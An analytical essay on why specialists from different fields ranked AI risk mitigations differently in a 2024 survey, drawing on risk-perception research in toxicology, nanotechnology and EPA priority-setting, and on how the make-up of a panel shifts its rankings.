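Surveys repeatedly find that people in industry are less enthusiastic than others about telling public authorities what they are doing, and that specialists give higher odds of the most extreme disasters than superforecasters do. The second finding is based on more people, but only the first is about mitigation measures, and the groups behind it were very small.

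The two other surveys of measures grouped people by employer rather than by the five fields in the 2024 survey, so they can't show whether infrastructure specialists really favour information security or democracy specialists dislike risk thresholds. There seems to be no second survey in which specialists from those fields chose from the same list of measures. The evidence for most of the differences between fields therefore comes from a single survey with 8 to 29 people in each group.

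Researchers could recruit larger groups than in 2024. In the Delphi study, 84 experts claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 100 in discrimination, and 96 in disinformation and surveillance. The corresponding groups in 2024 had 12 to 14 people each. The Delphi researchers recommend a further study of how effective and tractable different mitigations are. Researchers could use that study to properly test the differences between fields found in 2024 if they asked each expert for one main field and published the first-round answers by field.

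## Why professional background shapes judgements of risk

The 2024 survey recorded what specialists chose but not how they came to their views. Other researchers have studied similar disagreements since the 1950s, among company executives, toxicologists, nuclear scientists and people who work on nanotechnology. Their work suggests several explanations. Training may lead specialists to focus on familiar problems, or they may know more about the harm they study. People's jobs and values may also influence what they see as risky. And people who already fear a harm may be more likely to make a career of studying it.

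When a biosecurity expert favours a measure because of knowledge that others lack, the others should probably listen, but they should be more careful if the expert's employer is the reason. The explanations are hard to separate, though, because all of them could be true of the same person.

### Training directs attention

Someone who has spent years solving one kind of problem learns to notice its signs, and may come to see that problem too readily. In a 1958 study, Dearborn and Simon asked 23 executives from one manufacturing company to read a long case about a steel company and name the most important problem it faced. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. A gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The result is suggestive, but it depends heavily on the answers of six people.

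Later research weakened the idea that experience draws managers to familiar problems. In *Selectivity and selective perception*, Walsh looked at managers' entire work histories, gave them a loosely defined decision to work on, and found that they were not narrow thinkers. In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) repeated that study and the earlier one, and concluded that the two had probably disagreed because their procedures differed. Managers noticed a broader range of problems when researchers encouraged them to name more. The links between managers' experience and what they noticed were also mostly negative, so experience may work less by drawing people to familiar problems than by leading them to overlook others.

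Respondents to the 2024 survey had to rate all 27 measures against all four harms, which made it hard to overlook any of them. If professional background affects which measures experts think of, the five groups should differ least in these ratings. They should differ more in the top-ten selections, where each person left out 17 measures, and most when they have to name measures without a list. Uuk and colleagues asked an open question about other measures that a regulator could require, but they summarised the suggestions for the whole sample rather than by group.

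Information security is familiar work for infrastructure specialists, so attention to familiar tasks could easily explain why they favoured it. This explanation fits AI safety specialists less well, because they mostly passed over the measures closest to their daily work, such as adversarial robustness and harmlessness training.

### Specialists know more about their own harm

Differences between fields don't necessarily reflect bias. An election researcher who has watched several propaganda campaigns get past a platform's filters has a good reason to doubt filters, while a power engineer who has never seen this happen lacks that reason.

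*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, argues that skilled intuition can develop from experience only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and people have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

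Neonatal intensive care nursing meets these conditions. Some nurses could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, partly from signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting does not meet the conditions, and Kahneman and Klein cite research by Tetlock in which highly educated experts' forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

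Most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good at judging unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Professionals find it hard to tell where their own skill ends, and their confidence is not a reliable sign that they are right.

Kahneman and Klein did not write about AI policy, but their conditions suggest that the five fields know different things well:

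- AI safety researchers can try to break a filter and see within minutes whether they succeeded. They get no such feedback on whether a measure would prevent a catastrophe.
- Bias researchers can measure how a system treats two groups before and after a change.
- People who protect infrastructure see outages and attempted attacks fairly often, so they can learn which defences hold.
- CBRN specialists study attacks that rarely happen. If there is no attack this year, they can't easily tell which safeguard deserves the credit, or whether anybody was planning one.
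- Democracy specialists can learn how a propaganda campaign works, but long-term effects on a political system are close to the kind of thing that Tetlock's experts could not predict.

If knowledge explains the survey results, specialists should be most sceptical of the mitigations they have seen fail. The AI safety group's choices fit this quite well. Respondents' comments describe several such failures: determined users get round harmlessness training, defences against jailbreaks may work only against the kinds of attack that engineers prepared for, and abilities removed by unlearning may come back. But Uuk and colleagues don't say which fields these comments came from. Unlearning was also unpopular in the other four groups, so doubting it doesn't seem to require special knowledge.

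The conditions apply to intuitive judgements. Survey respondents were free to deliberate, but a respondent with 108 ratings to fill in probably gave many of them on first impression.

### Employer and role

Some of the best evidence that experts' views vary with their employer comes from toxicology. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published a survey of American toxicologists in 1992. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, reports that 170 members of the Society of Toxicology took part, and that those in industry considered chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did. In *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put similar questions to British toxicologists and received 312 replies. The table shows how many in each group agreed with two of the statements.

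| Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, it will cause cancer in humans (US) | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| The same statement (Britain) | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's (Britain) | 52% | 37% | 50% |

In Britain, toxicologists in industry trusted animal tests more than academics did, except when a test found that a chemical causes cancer. Their employers' interests may have influenced their judgement. But government staff, who have no product to defend, also trusted cancer findings less, with agreement falling by 15 points. There is also a scientific reason to treat these findings differently. Most British toxicologists (85.5%) thought that animal tests overestimate human cancer risk, because some of the effects that lead to cancer occur only at high doses.

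The British gap on cancer was also much smaller than the American one. By a rough calculation from the published group sizes, a ten-point gap between industry and universities could easily be due to chance.

People with the same kind of employer may still judge risks differently because they do different work. In 2007 Powell published interviews with 20 scientists about nanotechnology, which uses materials and devices built at a scale of billionths of a metre. Most of those who developed such materials saw no new or substantial risks, while most of those who might later study the health effects worried about risks that nobody had foreseen.

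Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists versus Regulators*, tested this on a larger scale by asking 404 experts in the United States and Canada whether the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh its risks. Among scientists and engineers who develop the technology, 61% thought the benefits would be much greater, compared with 44% of those who study its effects on health and the environment and 28% of regulators. More than 80% of the developers and of the health and environment researchers worked at universities, so the type of employer probably doesn't explain the gap between those two groups. Their roles might explain it, or their disciplines, since most of the developers were physical scientists and few of the health and environment researchers were.

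AI safety specialists are hard to place in this scheme. They study the same models that developers build, but their job is to find faults, which makes them more like toxicologists. Their support for limits on AI models suggests that the comparison with toxicologists is the better one.

An expert's role could also shape their priorities through self-interest. Bias and democracy specialists strongly supported access for researchers, which would help their own work. AI safety researchers would benefit too, but only 21% of them chose vetted access and 34% chose advanced access. The survey had just six respondents from industry, so it provides little evidence about employers' influence. The best evidence on that still comes from two other surveys, which found that people in industry are less keen than others on notifying public authorities.

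### Discipline and values

In *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), Barke and Jenkins-Smith compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

The life scientists tended to see greater environmental risks overall, not just from nuclear waste. Their disagreement with the physicists may therefore have as much to do with a general attitude to risk as with who understands nuclear waste. A physicist might attribute it to life scientists not understanding reactors, and a biologist might attribute it to physicists not understanding what radiation does to living things.

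The nanotechnology survey supports this. Beaudrie and colleagues used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the variation in how risky people considered nanotechnology could be explained by different factors. Whether someone was a developer, a health and environment researcher or a regulator explained 3.9% of the variation. Adding gender, education, discipline and employer raised this to 7.9%. Adding people's opinions on whether the risks were new, their attitudes to regulation, and how dangerous they considered ten other things, including vaccines, pesticides and nuclear power, raised it to 39.3%. With all these factors included, the differences between the three groups were no longer statistically significant.

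Views on other technologies added more than any other single factor. A chemist's opinion of vaccines is not evidence of how risky nanotechnology is, so this seems to reflect a general disposition to see technology as dangerous or safe.

The conclusion that attitudes matter and jobs don't has two problems. Working as a regulator may make a person more cautious, in which case the job still affects judgements of risk through the attitude. Some of the survey's questions about regulation were also close to direct questions about risk, such as whether the government should restrict commercial development until studies have shown how to control the risks. People who agreed with that probably saw some risk in nanotechnology.

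Toxicologists show a similar pattern on narrower scientific questions. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that Canadian toxicologists' technical judgements were associated with their employer, their gender and their general outlook on society. In the later British survey, toxicologists who considered everyday hazards riskier were also more likely to think that an unnamed chemical probably causes cancer in humans. But the correlation was only 0.14, so one answer explains about 2% of the variation in the other.

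According to *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, a review of research on how people assess risk, values and ideologies influence scientists especially when they work at the limits of their expertise. Most respondents to the 2024 survey were in that position much of the time, because they had to rate measures against harms that other people study.

If values drive the choices, people should favour the same kinds of measures whatever the harm. Cautious people would favour thresholds, bans and staged deployment, as AI safety specialists did. A concern for public accountability might explain why democracy and bias specialists made such similar choices. But cautious people should presumably also want companies to assess risks before training a model, a measure AI safety specialists chose far less often than anyone else.

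### People choose a field because they fear its harm

Researchers' views on risk can influence which field they choose. A biologist who worries about engineered viruses is more likely to move into biosecurity than one who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Biosecurity specialists would then be more worried than other biologists, even if the work never changed anyone's mind.

The evidence for self-selection is mostly indirect. Specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave higher odds of extinction than superforecasters did. Self-selection could explain the difference, but so could the specialists' greater knowledge or too much time spent thinking about one danger.

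The nanotechnology survey has the same difficulty. Beaudrie and colleagues measured how strongly people favoured precaution, on a scale where zero is the average for all respondents and one unit is a standard deviation. Regulators scored 0.43, health and environment researchers 0.06 and developers −0.29. Because each person answered only once, the survey can't show whether regulators were already cautious when they took the job or became cautious while doing it.

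Experts with more recent degrees saw a little more risk in nanotechnology, which is weak evidence against the idea that years in a field make people more afraid. However, the effect was very small, and older and younger scientists may differ for other reasons.

Some of the difference in risk ratings between British toxicologists in universities and those in industry could come from who took the jobs rather than from the jobs themselves. For 27 of 29 hazards, women were more likely than men to rate the risk as moderate or high, and women made up 38% of the toxicologists in universities but only 23% of those in industry. Slovic and colleagues wrote that separating the causes would take further research.

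Self-selection mainly concerns how bad specialists think their own harm is, which the 2024 survey did not ask. It could still affect the top-ten selections, because people who worry most about one harm should pick the measures that work best against it. To check this roughly, one can compare each group's favourites with the ratings that all 76 respondents gave for that group's harm:

- Respondents rated filtering second only to incident reports and audits against CBRN risks, and it was one of the CBRN specialists' joint favourites.
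- Advanced access for researchers had the highest rating against bias, and it was a joint favourite of the bias specialists.
- Incident reports had the highest rating against damage to democracy, but only three of the 13 democracy specialists chose them.
- Information security had a slightly below-average rating for critical sectors, yet seven of the eight infrastructure specialists chose it.

Only two of the four groups fit the pattern. The democracy and infrastructure specialists may know something that the other respondents missed, or they may have been considering different harms.

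### How large are the differences?

There is a good case that researchers have overstated how much professional background shapes judgements of risk. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not properly separate expertise from social and demographic factors that are also related to how people see risk.

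Rowe and Wright compared experts with lay people, so their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to differences between experts, but comparisons between experts have the same weakness. Women made up 37% of the respondents to the 2024 survey, and Uuk and colleagues don't report how many of these women worked in each field. If there were many more women among the bias specialists than among the AI safety specialists, some of the difference between those two groups might be due to gender rather than field.

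Experts in the same profession can also disagree more with one another than with other groups. Slovic and colleagues showed the British toxicologists the results of four real studies of a chemical in rats and mice, and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight of the 312 gave the same four answers as the official American panel. For male mice, 28% agreed with it.

Yet a factor that explains little of the variation between individuals can still make a visible difference between groups. Among nanotechnology experts, 61% of developers but 28% of regulators thought the benefits would be much greater than the risks. By a rough calculation from the published averages, an expert's professional group explained only about 6% of the variation in answers to that question. Knowing someone's job would not help much in guessing their answer, but a committee of developers would probably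 reach different conclusions from a committee of regulators.

When the three nanotechnology groups rated the danger of 14 uses and situations, the order was much the same in all three, although regulators gave higher ratings than developers. So professional background may change how worried people are without changing their priorities much. If that were also true of AI, ratings would differ more by field than rankings would. The five groups' top-ten choices are consistent with this, since they differ only modestly more than those of randomly formed groups would, but the groups are so small that this is weak evidence.

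### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different expectations about four kinds of observation.

| Explanation | Ratings inside and outside one's own field | People who change field or job | Views before and after training | Accuracy when the answer becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Groups differ little once everybody rates the full list | Views shift gradually | Groups grow apart | People miss problems outside their field |
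| Knowledge | Specialists differ from others mainly on their own harm | Views shift as people learn the new subject | Groups grow apart | Specialists do best on their own harm |
| Employer and role | Groups differ on measures that affect their own work | Views shift soon after the change | Little changes until people take a job | Errors favour the employer |
| Values | People lean the same way on every harm | Views stay much the same | Groups differ from the start | Errors lean the same way on every harm |
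| Self-selection | Specialists consider their own harm worse than others do | Views shift before the move | Groups differ from the start | Specialists overestimate their own harm |

These expectations are simplified. For instance, a degree course can teach values as well as facts, so differences in values might also grow during training.

Comparing ratings across risks could help show whether specialists favour a mitigation because of what they know or because they like it in general. Suppose CBRN specialists rate filtering 4.5 out of 5 against CBRN risks and 3.5 against bias, while everybody else rates it 4.0 and 3.0. The specialists are half a point more favourable in both cases, so they seem to like filters in general. If they instead rated it 4.5 and 3.0, they would differ from everybody else only on CBRN risks, and their knowledge of that field would be a much better explanation.

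Uuk and colleagues could do this calculation now from their unpublished data. It would not work for the AI safety group, because none of the four harms is specific to its field.

None of the AI surveys discussed above followed people as they changed field, or asked them the same questions before and after training. The closest evidence comes from the eight-week discussion between people worried about AI and sceptics, in which median estimates barely moved. Eight weeks is much shorter than a career, but the result suggests that hearing what the other side knows does not quickly remove a disagreement, which fits a difference in values better than a difference in knowledge.

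AI research has made the most progress in testing how accurate people's judgements are. Researchers have already checked forecasts of how well a model would do on a virology test and how much models would help novices in a laboratory. For other risks, such tests used to be very rare. In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe tested whether insurance underwriters judge life-threatening risks more accurately than students do. They found only one earlier study of how accurately experts and lay people judge the size of risks, and it had just 15 experts from a mixture of backgrounds.

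Specialists did not do well on either question. The virologists' prediction for the laboratory trial was further off than the superforecasters', which is weak evidence against the idea that specialists know more. But no virologist had much experience watching beginners work with AI models, so Kahneman and Klein would probably not expect them to have skilled intuition about this. These tests also concerned how dangerous AI is. None tested whether any of the 27 measures would reduce the danger, which is what the specialists disagreed about.

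### Why did AI safety specialists avoid assessments before training?

The clearest difference between fields in the 2024 survey is a good test case for the explanations. Only 7% of AI safety specialists chose pre-development risk assessments, compared with 51% of the other respondents. But about half of the specialists chose pre-deployment risk assessments.

An obvious explanation is that respondents doubt anyone can assess a model's risks before it exists, because the assessor has to predict what the model will be able to do instead of testing it. Several respondents wrote that current forecasting methods are poor and that abilities can emerge unexpectedly during training. Others said that specific harms are hard to predict so early.

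This would be a difference in knowledge, since AI safety specialists probably know more than the other groups about how such forecasts have gone wrong. Later events have partly supported the specialists. For example, a model matched top experts on a virology test years earlier than most forecasters expected.

The appendix on the workshop, where 15 people at an AI safety conference rated 37 draft measures, provides some further evidence. It seems to list the measures in order of rating, because the first five and last five are the same ones that Uuk and colleagues name as the highest and lowest rated. Pre-deployment assessments are third and pre-development assessments 26th. So a second group of AI safety people, which may overlap with the first, also seems to have rated pre-development assessments much lower than pre-deployment ones.

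The workshop result also makes a rival explanation less likely, namely that some people in the main survey didn't want to use two of their ten choices on risk assessments. Workshop participants rated each measure separately, so they had no reason to mark one down for overlapping with another. The other four groups don't seem to have minded the overlap either, since they gave 24 votes to the earlier assessment and 25 to the later one.

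Still, doubts about forecasting are only a possible explanation for the vote. Uuk and colleagues don't say which fields the sceptics came from, so they could all have been CBRN specialists. Respondents could mark a measure "not feasible", but few did so for pre-development assessments. The three measures with the most such answers were customer screening (9%), unlearning (8%) and safety cases (7%), so the figure for pre-development assessments can't have been above about 7%. At most five people considered these assessments infeasible against all four harms, although 27 AI safety specialists left them out. Most of the 27 must have thought that companies could do the assessments, at least imperfectly, but that ten other measures would do more good.

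The comments suggest other possible reasons:

Some respondents feared that a badly implemented assessment would become "security theatre", and several wanted independent experts involved rather than leaving it to the industry. This distrust of whoever does the assessment can't explain much on its own, because respondents had the same worry about assessments before deployment, which half of the AI safety specialists still chose.

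Several respondents thought a favourable forecast might help a company justify training a dangerous model. This objection applies specifically to the earlier assessment. AI safety specialists might well share it, but the published results do not show how many did.

**A preference for firmer limits.** More than half of the AI safety specialists chose intolerable risk thresholds, which can also stop a company from developing a model further. They may have thought these thresholds made an early assessment unnecessary. But CBRN specialists supported thresholds just as strongly, and seven of the 12 also chose the early assessment.

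Experts outside AI safety supported pre-development assessments well above the level expected from random choice, while support within the field was far below it. Engineers who build power stations and dams have to consider safety before construction begins, and infrastructure specialists may expect the same of AI companies. If so, their training leads them to apply a habit from their own field to a technology where it may not work as well. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't explain why half of the bias specialists also supported these assessments.

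Doubt about forecasting seems the best explanation, mainly because it accounts for the contrast between the two assessments. It would also be fairly easy to test. Forecasts about the next model can be checked within months, so people can get the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill. Some respondents suggested using small models to predict what a larger one will be able to do. Researchers could show members of all five fields results from smaller models, ask them to predict the abilities of a forthcoming one, and score the answers after its release. If everybody did badly, the AI safety specialists would have been right to prefer testing a finished model, whereas good forecasts would favour the other four fields.

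## How a panel's make-up changes its ranking

If the AI safety specialists had not taken part in the 2024 survey, pre-development risk assessments would have ranked fourth out of the 27 measures instead of 16th, without any expert changing their mind. A panel's organisers can therefore affect its conclusions by choosing whom to invite.

We can measure this effect by treating each expert's ten selections as votes and changing only the weight of each of the five groups.

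### Counting people or counting fields

Uuk and colleagues counted every person equally, which gave AI safety specialists 38% of the votes and infrastructure specialists 11%. An alternative is to weight the five fields equally by calculating the percentage of each group that chose a measure, then averaging the five percentages.

Pre-development assessments got votes from 2 of the 29 AI safety specialists, 5 of the 8 infrastructure specialists, 5 of the 13 democracy specialists, 7 of the 12 CBRN specialists and 7 of the 14 bias specialists. The two methods give:

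- Equal weight for each person: (2 + 5 + 5 + 7 + 7) ÷ 76 = 34%
- Equal weight for each field: (6.9% + 62.5% + 38.5% + 58.3% + 50.0%) ÷ 5 = 43%

The next table shows the measures that stay at the top and some of those that move furthest.

| Measure | Each person counts equally | Each field counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 64% (1st) | 62% (1st) |
| Whistleblower protections | 54% (3rd) | 53% (2nd) |
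| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 53% (4th) | 53% (3rd) |
| Incident reports | 55% (2nd) | 52% (4th) |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 49% (5th) | 48% (5th) |
| Pre-development risk assessments | 34% (16th) | 43% (8th) |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 45% (joint 7th) | 42% (11th) |
| Staged deployment | 41% (joint 10th) | 36% (17th) |

The top five are the same with or without the weighting, so they don't depend on the large number of AI safety specialists. Their order changes, but only about one percentage point separates second place from fourth. The weighting matters more further down the list. Staged deployment falls furthest because 17 of its 31 votes came from AI safety specialists.

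Neither method is neutral. If every field counts equally, one infrastructure specialist has 3.6 times as much influence as one AI safety specialist. Counting every person equally makes a field's influence depend on how many of its members the researchers invited and how many replied. The researchers invited about three times as many people from AI safety as from infrastructure, but that isn't a reason to give AI safety three times as much influence.

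### Two panels that disagree

Suppose a regulator consults only some of the fields. A "security panel" consists of the AI safety, infrastructure and CBRN specialists, and a "civic panel" of the democracy and bias specialists. Every field counts equally within its panel.

| Measure | Security panel | Civic panel |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 70% (1st) | 52% (7th) |
| Advanced information security | 60% (2nd) | 15% (25th) |
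| Incident reports | 58% (3rd) | 44% (12th) |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 51% (4th) | 45% (10th) |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 50% (5th) | 29% (18th) |
| Whistleblower protections | 46% (8th) | 63% (1st) |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 48% (7th) | 60% (2nd) |
| External assessment of testing | 33% (17th) | 59% (3rd) |
| Advanced access for researchers | 25% (21st) | 59% (4th) |
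| Vetted researcher access | 24% (joint 23rd) | 55% (5th) |

The two panels' top five measures do not overlap. A regulator would make protecting model weights one of its first priorities if it consulted the security panel, but would put it almost last if it consulted the civic panel.

These figures are unstable because the groups other than AI safety have only 8 to 14 people each. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is 16 percentage points either way for the security panel and 19 for the civic panel. If one democracy specialist had chosen audits instead of vetted researcher access, audits would have ranked fifth in the civic panel, and the two panels' top fives would have had a measure in common.

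The choice of panels also exaggerates the disagreement, because it puts together the groups that voted most alike. Of the ten ways to divide five groups into a pair and a trio, this is the only one in which the two top fives have no measure in common. In the other nine, they share between one and three measures, always including audits. Overall, audits make the top five in 19 of the 20 possible panels.

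### What a mixed panel costs each field

The next table compares how well each panel's list suits the specialists in each field. It shows how many of the list's five measures the average specialist had included in their own ten. The mixed list is the top five when all five fields count equally. Five measures picked at random would score 1.9 on average.

| Field | Mixed list | Security panel's list | Civic panel's list |
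|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Critical infrastructure | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| CBRN | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Democratic processes | 2.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Bias | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

A random list would suit infrastructure specialists better than the civic panel's list, and democracy specialists better than the security panel's list. The mixed list suits every field reasonably well, and no field loses more than half a measure on average compared with its own panel's list.

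This comparison makes all three lists look slightly better than they are, because the same votes were used to create and evaluate them. It still suggests that each of these fields would give up fairly little in a compromise.

### Choices behind a combined ranking

Producing a single list requires deciding how much weight to give each harm, as well as each group. Giving CBRN specialists more votes would not be a good way to give CBRN risks more weight, because these specialists chose measures against systemic risk as a whole, not only CBRN risks. The ratings for each harm are a better starting point.

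Across the four harms, an average of 72% of respondents agreed that vetted researcher access would work, compared with 67% for input and output filtering. But filtering did better against CBRN risks, by 84% to 72%. If CBRN risks get more than 46% of the weight and the other three harms share the rest equally, filtering ranks above researcher access. Someone who thinks a pandemic would do more damage than the other harms combined might well give CBRN risks that much weight.

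An average can also hide a low rating for a particular harm. Filtering has a higher average than transparent governance structures (67% against 64%), but its lowest rating for any harm is 51%, compared with 61% for transparent governance. A regulator who wants the most benefit overall would prefer filtering, but one who wants some protection against every harm might prefer transparent governance.

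The regulator could keep a separate ranking for each harm instead of averaging. Filtering would then be one of the four highest-rated measures against CBRN risks but only joint 13th against damage to democracy. Separate rankings are more informative, but a regulator without enough money for every measure would still have to decide what to do first.

Ranks are also a poor substitute for measurements. In a document on ways to score toxic chemicals, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2014) warned that arithmetic on ranks can give the false impression that the size of the ranks means something. The agency also expected the weighting of cancer against other diseases to be among the most controversial steps in scoring.

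The document includes a worked example that scores six imaginary chemicals in two ways. The first method ranks the chemicals by toxicity and multiplies the ranks by weights for the type and severity of disease. The second uses the same weights but replaces the ranks with the actual toxicity figures, which moves chemical A from second place to fourth and chemical E from fifth to second. The order changes because some chemicals are hundreds of times as toxic as others, and ranks don't reflect the size of those differences.

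Averaging the percentages for each group of AI specialists, as in the calculations above, at least preserves the size of the gaps, whereas if the groups' ranks were averaged, a gap of one vote would count the same as a gap of seven.

### The best measures may not make the best set

A list of the best individual measures can be a bad plan if the measures do the same job. In an invented example, a model causes 100 harmful incidents a year. In 60 of them, criminals use it to prepare an attack, and in the other 40, hiring software built on the model rejects an applicant unfairly. The company can afford two of these three measures:

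| Measure | Attacks prevented | Unfair rejections prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Customer screening | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Regular bias testing | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Filtering and customer screening are the two best measures individually. But filtering stops 42 of the 45 attacks that screening would stop, so together they prevent only 53 incidents, and all 40 unfair rejections still happen. Filtering and bias testing together prevent 80 incidents.

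This comparison counts every incident equally. Adding screening to filtering prevents three more attacks, and adding bias testing instead prevents 30 unfair rejections. Screening is therefore the better addition only if an attack is more than ten times as bad as an unfair rejection. The weight given to each harm has to be applied to the incidents a measure prevents that the rest of the set does not.

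Respondents to the 2024 survey chose their ten measures as a set, but the published results count each measure separately and don't show which ones respondents wanted together. On average, respondents chose only 2.8 of the overall top five, so it would be wrong to read that list as the combination most experts proposed.

With the individual answers, researchers could check whether people who chose filtering tended to leave out customer screening, which would suggest they saw the two as substitutes. They could also find the set of five mitigations that gives the most respondents at least three of their own choices. Both calculations would use more of what the experts said, though neither would show which set works best.

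### EPA's separate rankings

About 75 EPA managers and staff faced a similar task when they compared 31 environmental problems, such as pesticides in food and abandoned waste sites, for *Unfinished Business* (1987). Separate work groups ranked the same problems by cancer risk, risk of other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials and poor visibility.

The cancer group ranked 26 of the problems, while the group for other illnesses used only three bands. The two groups sometimes reached very different results.

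| Environmental problem | Cancer | Other illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | Joint 1st | High |
| Radon gas in homes | Joint 1st | Medium |
| Inactive hazardous waste sites | 8th | Low |
| Common outdoor air pollutants, such as ozone and lead | 22nd | High |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | 25th | High |

The two EPA groups could both be right. The common air pollutants ranked low for cancer because there was not enough evidence that they caused it, but many people were breathing them at levels that could cause other illnesses. Because the groups ranked different health risks, they would have produced different lists even if their opinions had been identical. In the AI survey, by contrast, all five groups answered the same question about systemic risk as a whole.

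Each group also had to settle disagreements among its own members. In the cancer group, several people were very uneasy about numbering the problems, because neighbouring ranks might not reflect any real difference. Others thought numbers were acceptable if the report clearly stated the uncertainty. The group compromised by numbering the problems and sorting them into broad categories.

The group for other illnesses argued at length about radon. According to EPA, its best estimate put radon among the high risks, but the data were sparse and the model was unfamiliar. The evidence on common air pollutants was much stronger. Members disagreed about whether a risk should rank lower just because people know less about it, and they moved radon down to medium. Another reason was that the main effect, genetic mutation, was closely related to cancer, which the other group was covering.

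The 2024 survey has a similar problem, because "I don't know" lowers a measure's agreement score as much as "strongly disagree" does. 66% of respondents agreed that information security would reduce CBRN risks, but 16 of the 76 said they didn't know. Without those 16, agreement rises to 83%. Leaving out such answers makes sense if the score is meant to show how good a measure seems, but not if it is meant to show how widely experts are convinced of it.

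The choice of method also changed some of EPA's results. The group for other illnesses studied a few chemicals from each problem and scaled up its findings to the whole problem. Four problems, including pesticide residues in food, could fall in the high or medium band depending on how the group scaled up. It put all four in the high band, partly because the chemicals it had studied were such a small part of each problem.

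EPA did not merge the four groups' lists. Morgenstern, who directed policy analysis at the agency, explained in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987) that the project did not treat any type of risk as more important than another or try to add the types together. Morgenstern gave an example of the difficulty: nobody could say whether a low risk of birth defects in future generations mattered more than a larger number of stomach illnesses now.

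The project also ignored how easy each risk was to reduce, so its rankings did not translate directly into priorities. Morgenstern thought this made the work less threatening to the participants, who came from the offices that ran the agency's programmes. A low ranking could otherwise have looked like an argument for cutting a colleague's budget. An AI panel that includes company staff, auditors and researchers who want access to models would have similar interests at stake.

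### What critics said about the EPA rankings

In 1989 the head of EPA asked its Science Advisory Board to review the project. The board's committee of 39 outside experts praised the attempt to compare risks across programmes, but EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) describes several weaknesses:

- The 31 problems followed the agency's laws and departments, so the list mixed pollutants with their sources and with the people exposed to them.
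- It left out serious problems such as the loss of habitats and genetic diversity.
- The data were poor, and staff often had to fill gaps with their own judgement. The reviewers responsible for human health doubted that anyone could yet rank those risks accurately.
- The reviewers responsible for ecology and welfare disagreed with some of the economic assumptions behind the welfare rankings.

The first two criticisms also apply to the AI survey. Its 27 measures range from a single technique, such as unlearning, to a whole way of running a company, and all of them are for AI companies to carry out. Changing the weights of the five groups can't fix this, because no expert could vote for a measure that wasn't on the list.

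The committee thought that value judgements would be needed even with better data. Somebody would still have to decide, for instance, whether a danger to infants is worse than the same danger to old people. The committee concluded that such values should influence the rankings.

As the argument continued in Congress, one of the main questions about new legislation was whether to base priorities on relative risk at all (Congressional Research Service, 1994). People generally accepted that risk analysis was useful for summarising the science but disagreed about how objective the analysis was.

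Later projects often did try to produce one list. *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* (Konisky, 2001) reviewed the health rankings from such projects. EPA's regional offices, states and local governments had completed more than 40 of them. Many had combined separate rankings for health, ecosystems and quality of life, which was difficult because the three have no common unit.

Konisky also found that small differences in design could greatly affect the results. No two projects used the same list of problems. For example, EPA divided outdoor air pollution into three items, while Vermont treated it as one.

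Splitting an item in this way could have changed the AI ranking too. The 2024 survey listed vetted researcher access and advanced researcher access as separate measures, which received 27 and 30 votes. Some people chose both. The published results don't show how many, but the group counts mean that between 34 and 53 of the 76 respondents chose at least one. If all of them had voted for a single "researcher access" measure, it could have ranked anywhere from joint seventh to first, ahead of audits.

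## How to assemble and run a multidisciplinary risk panel

Anyone assembling a risk panel has to decide which fields to include, how many people to invite from each and how to combine their answers. Governments already have three panels on AI risk to learn from, and fields such as food safety and nuclear engineering have spent decades working out rules for these decisions.

### Three AI panels

The EU's Scientific Panel helps the AI Office enforce the AI Act, for example by alerting it to new systemic risks. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and does not recommend policies. A third body writes the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments requested at a 2023 summit in Britain.

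| | EU panel | UN panel | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60, for two years | 40, for three years | Over 100 contributors, advised by nominees of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU |
| Who chooses them | European Commission, after an open call | General Assembly, from a list the Secretary-General draws up after an open call | The chair picks the writers |
| Nationality | One to three from each EU or associated country, and at least four-fifths from these countries overall | At most two of any nationality | One adviser from each nation |
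| Required expertise | At least one of eight areas | AI and related fields | "Diverse perspectives and disciplines" |
| Current ties to AI companies | Not allowed | Allowed if disclosed | Writers described as independent |

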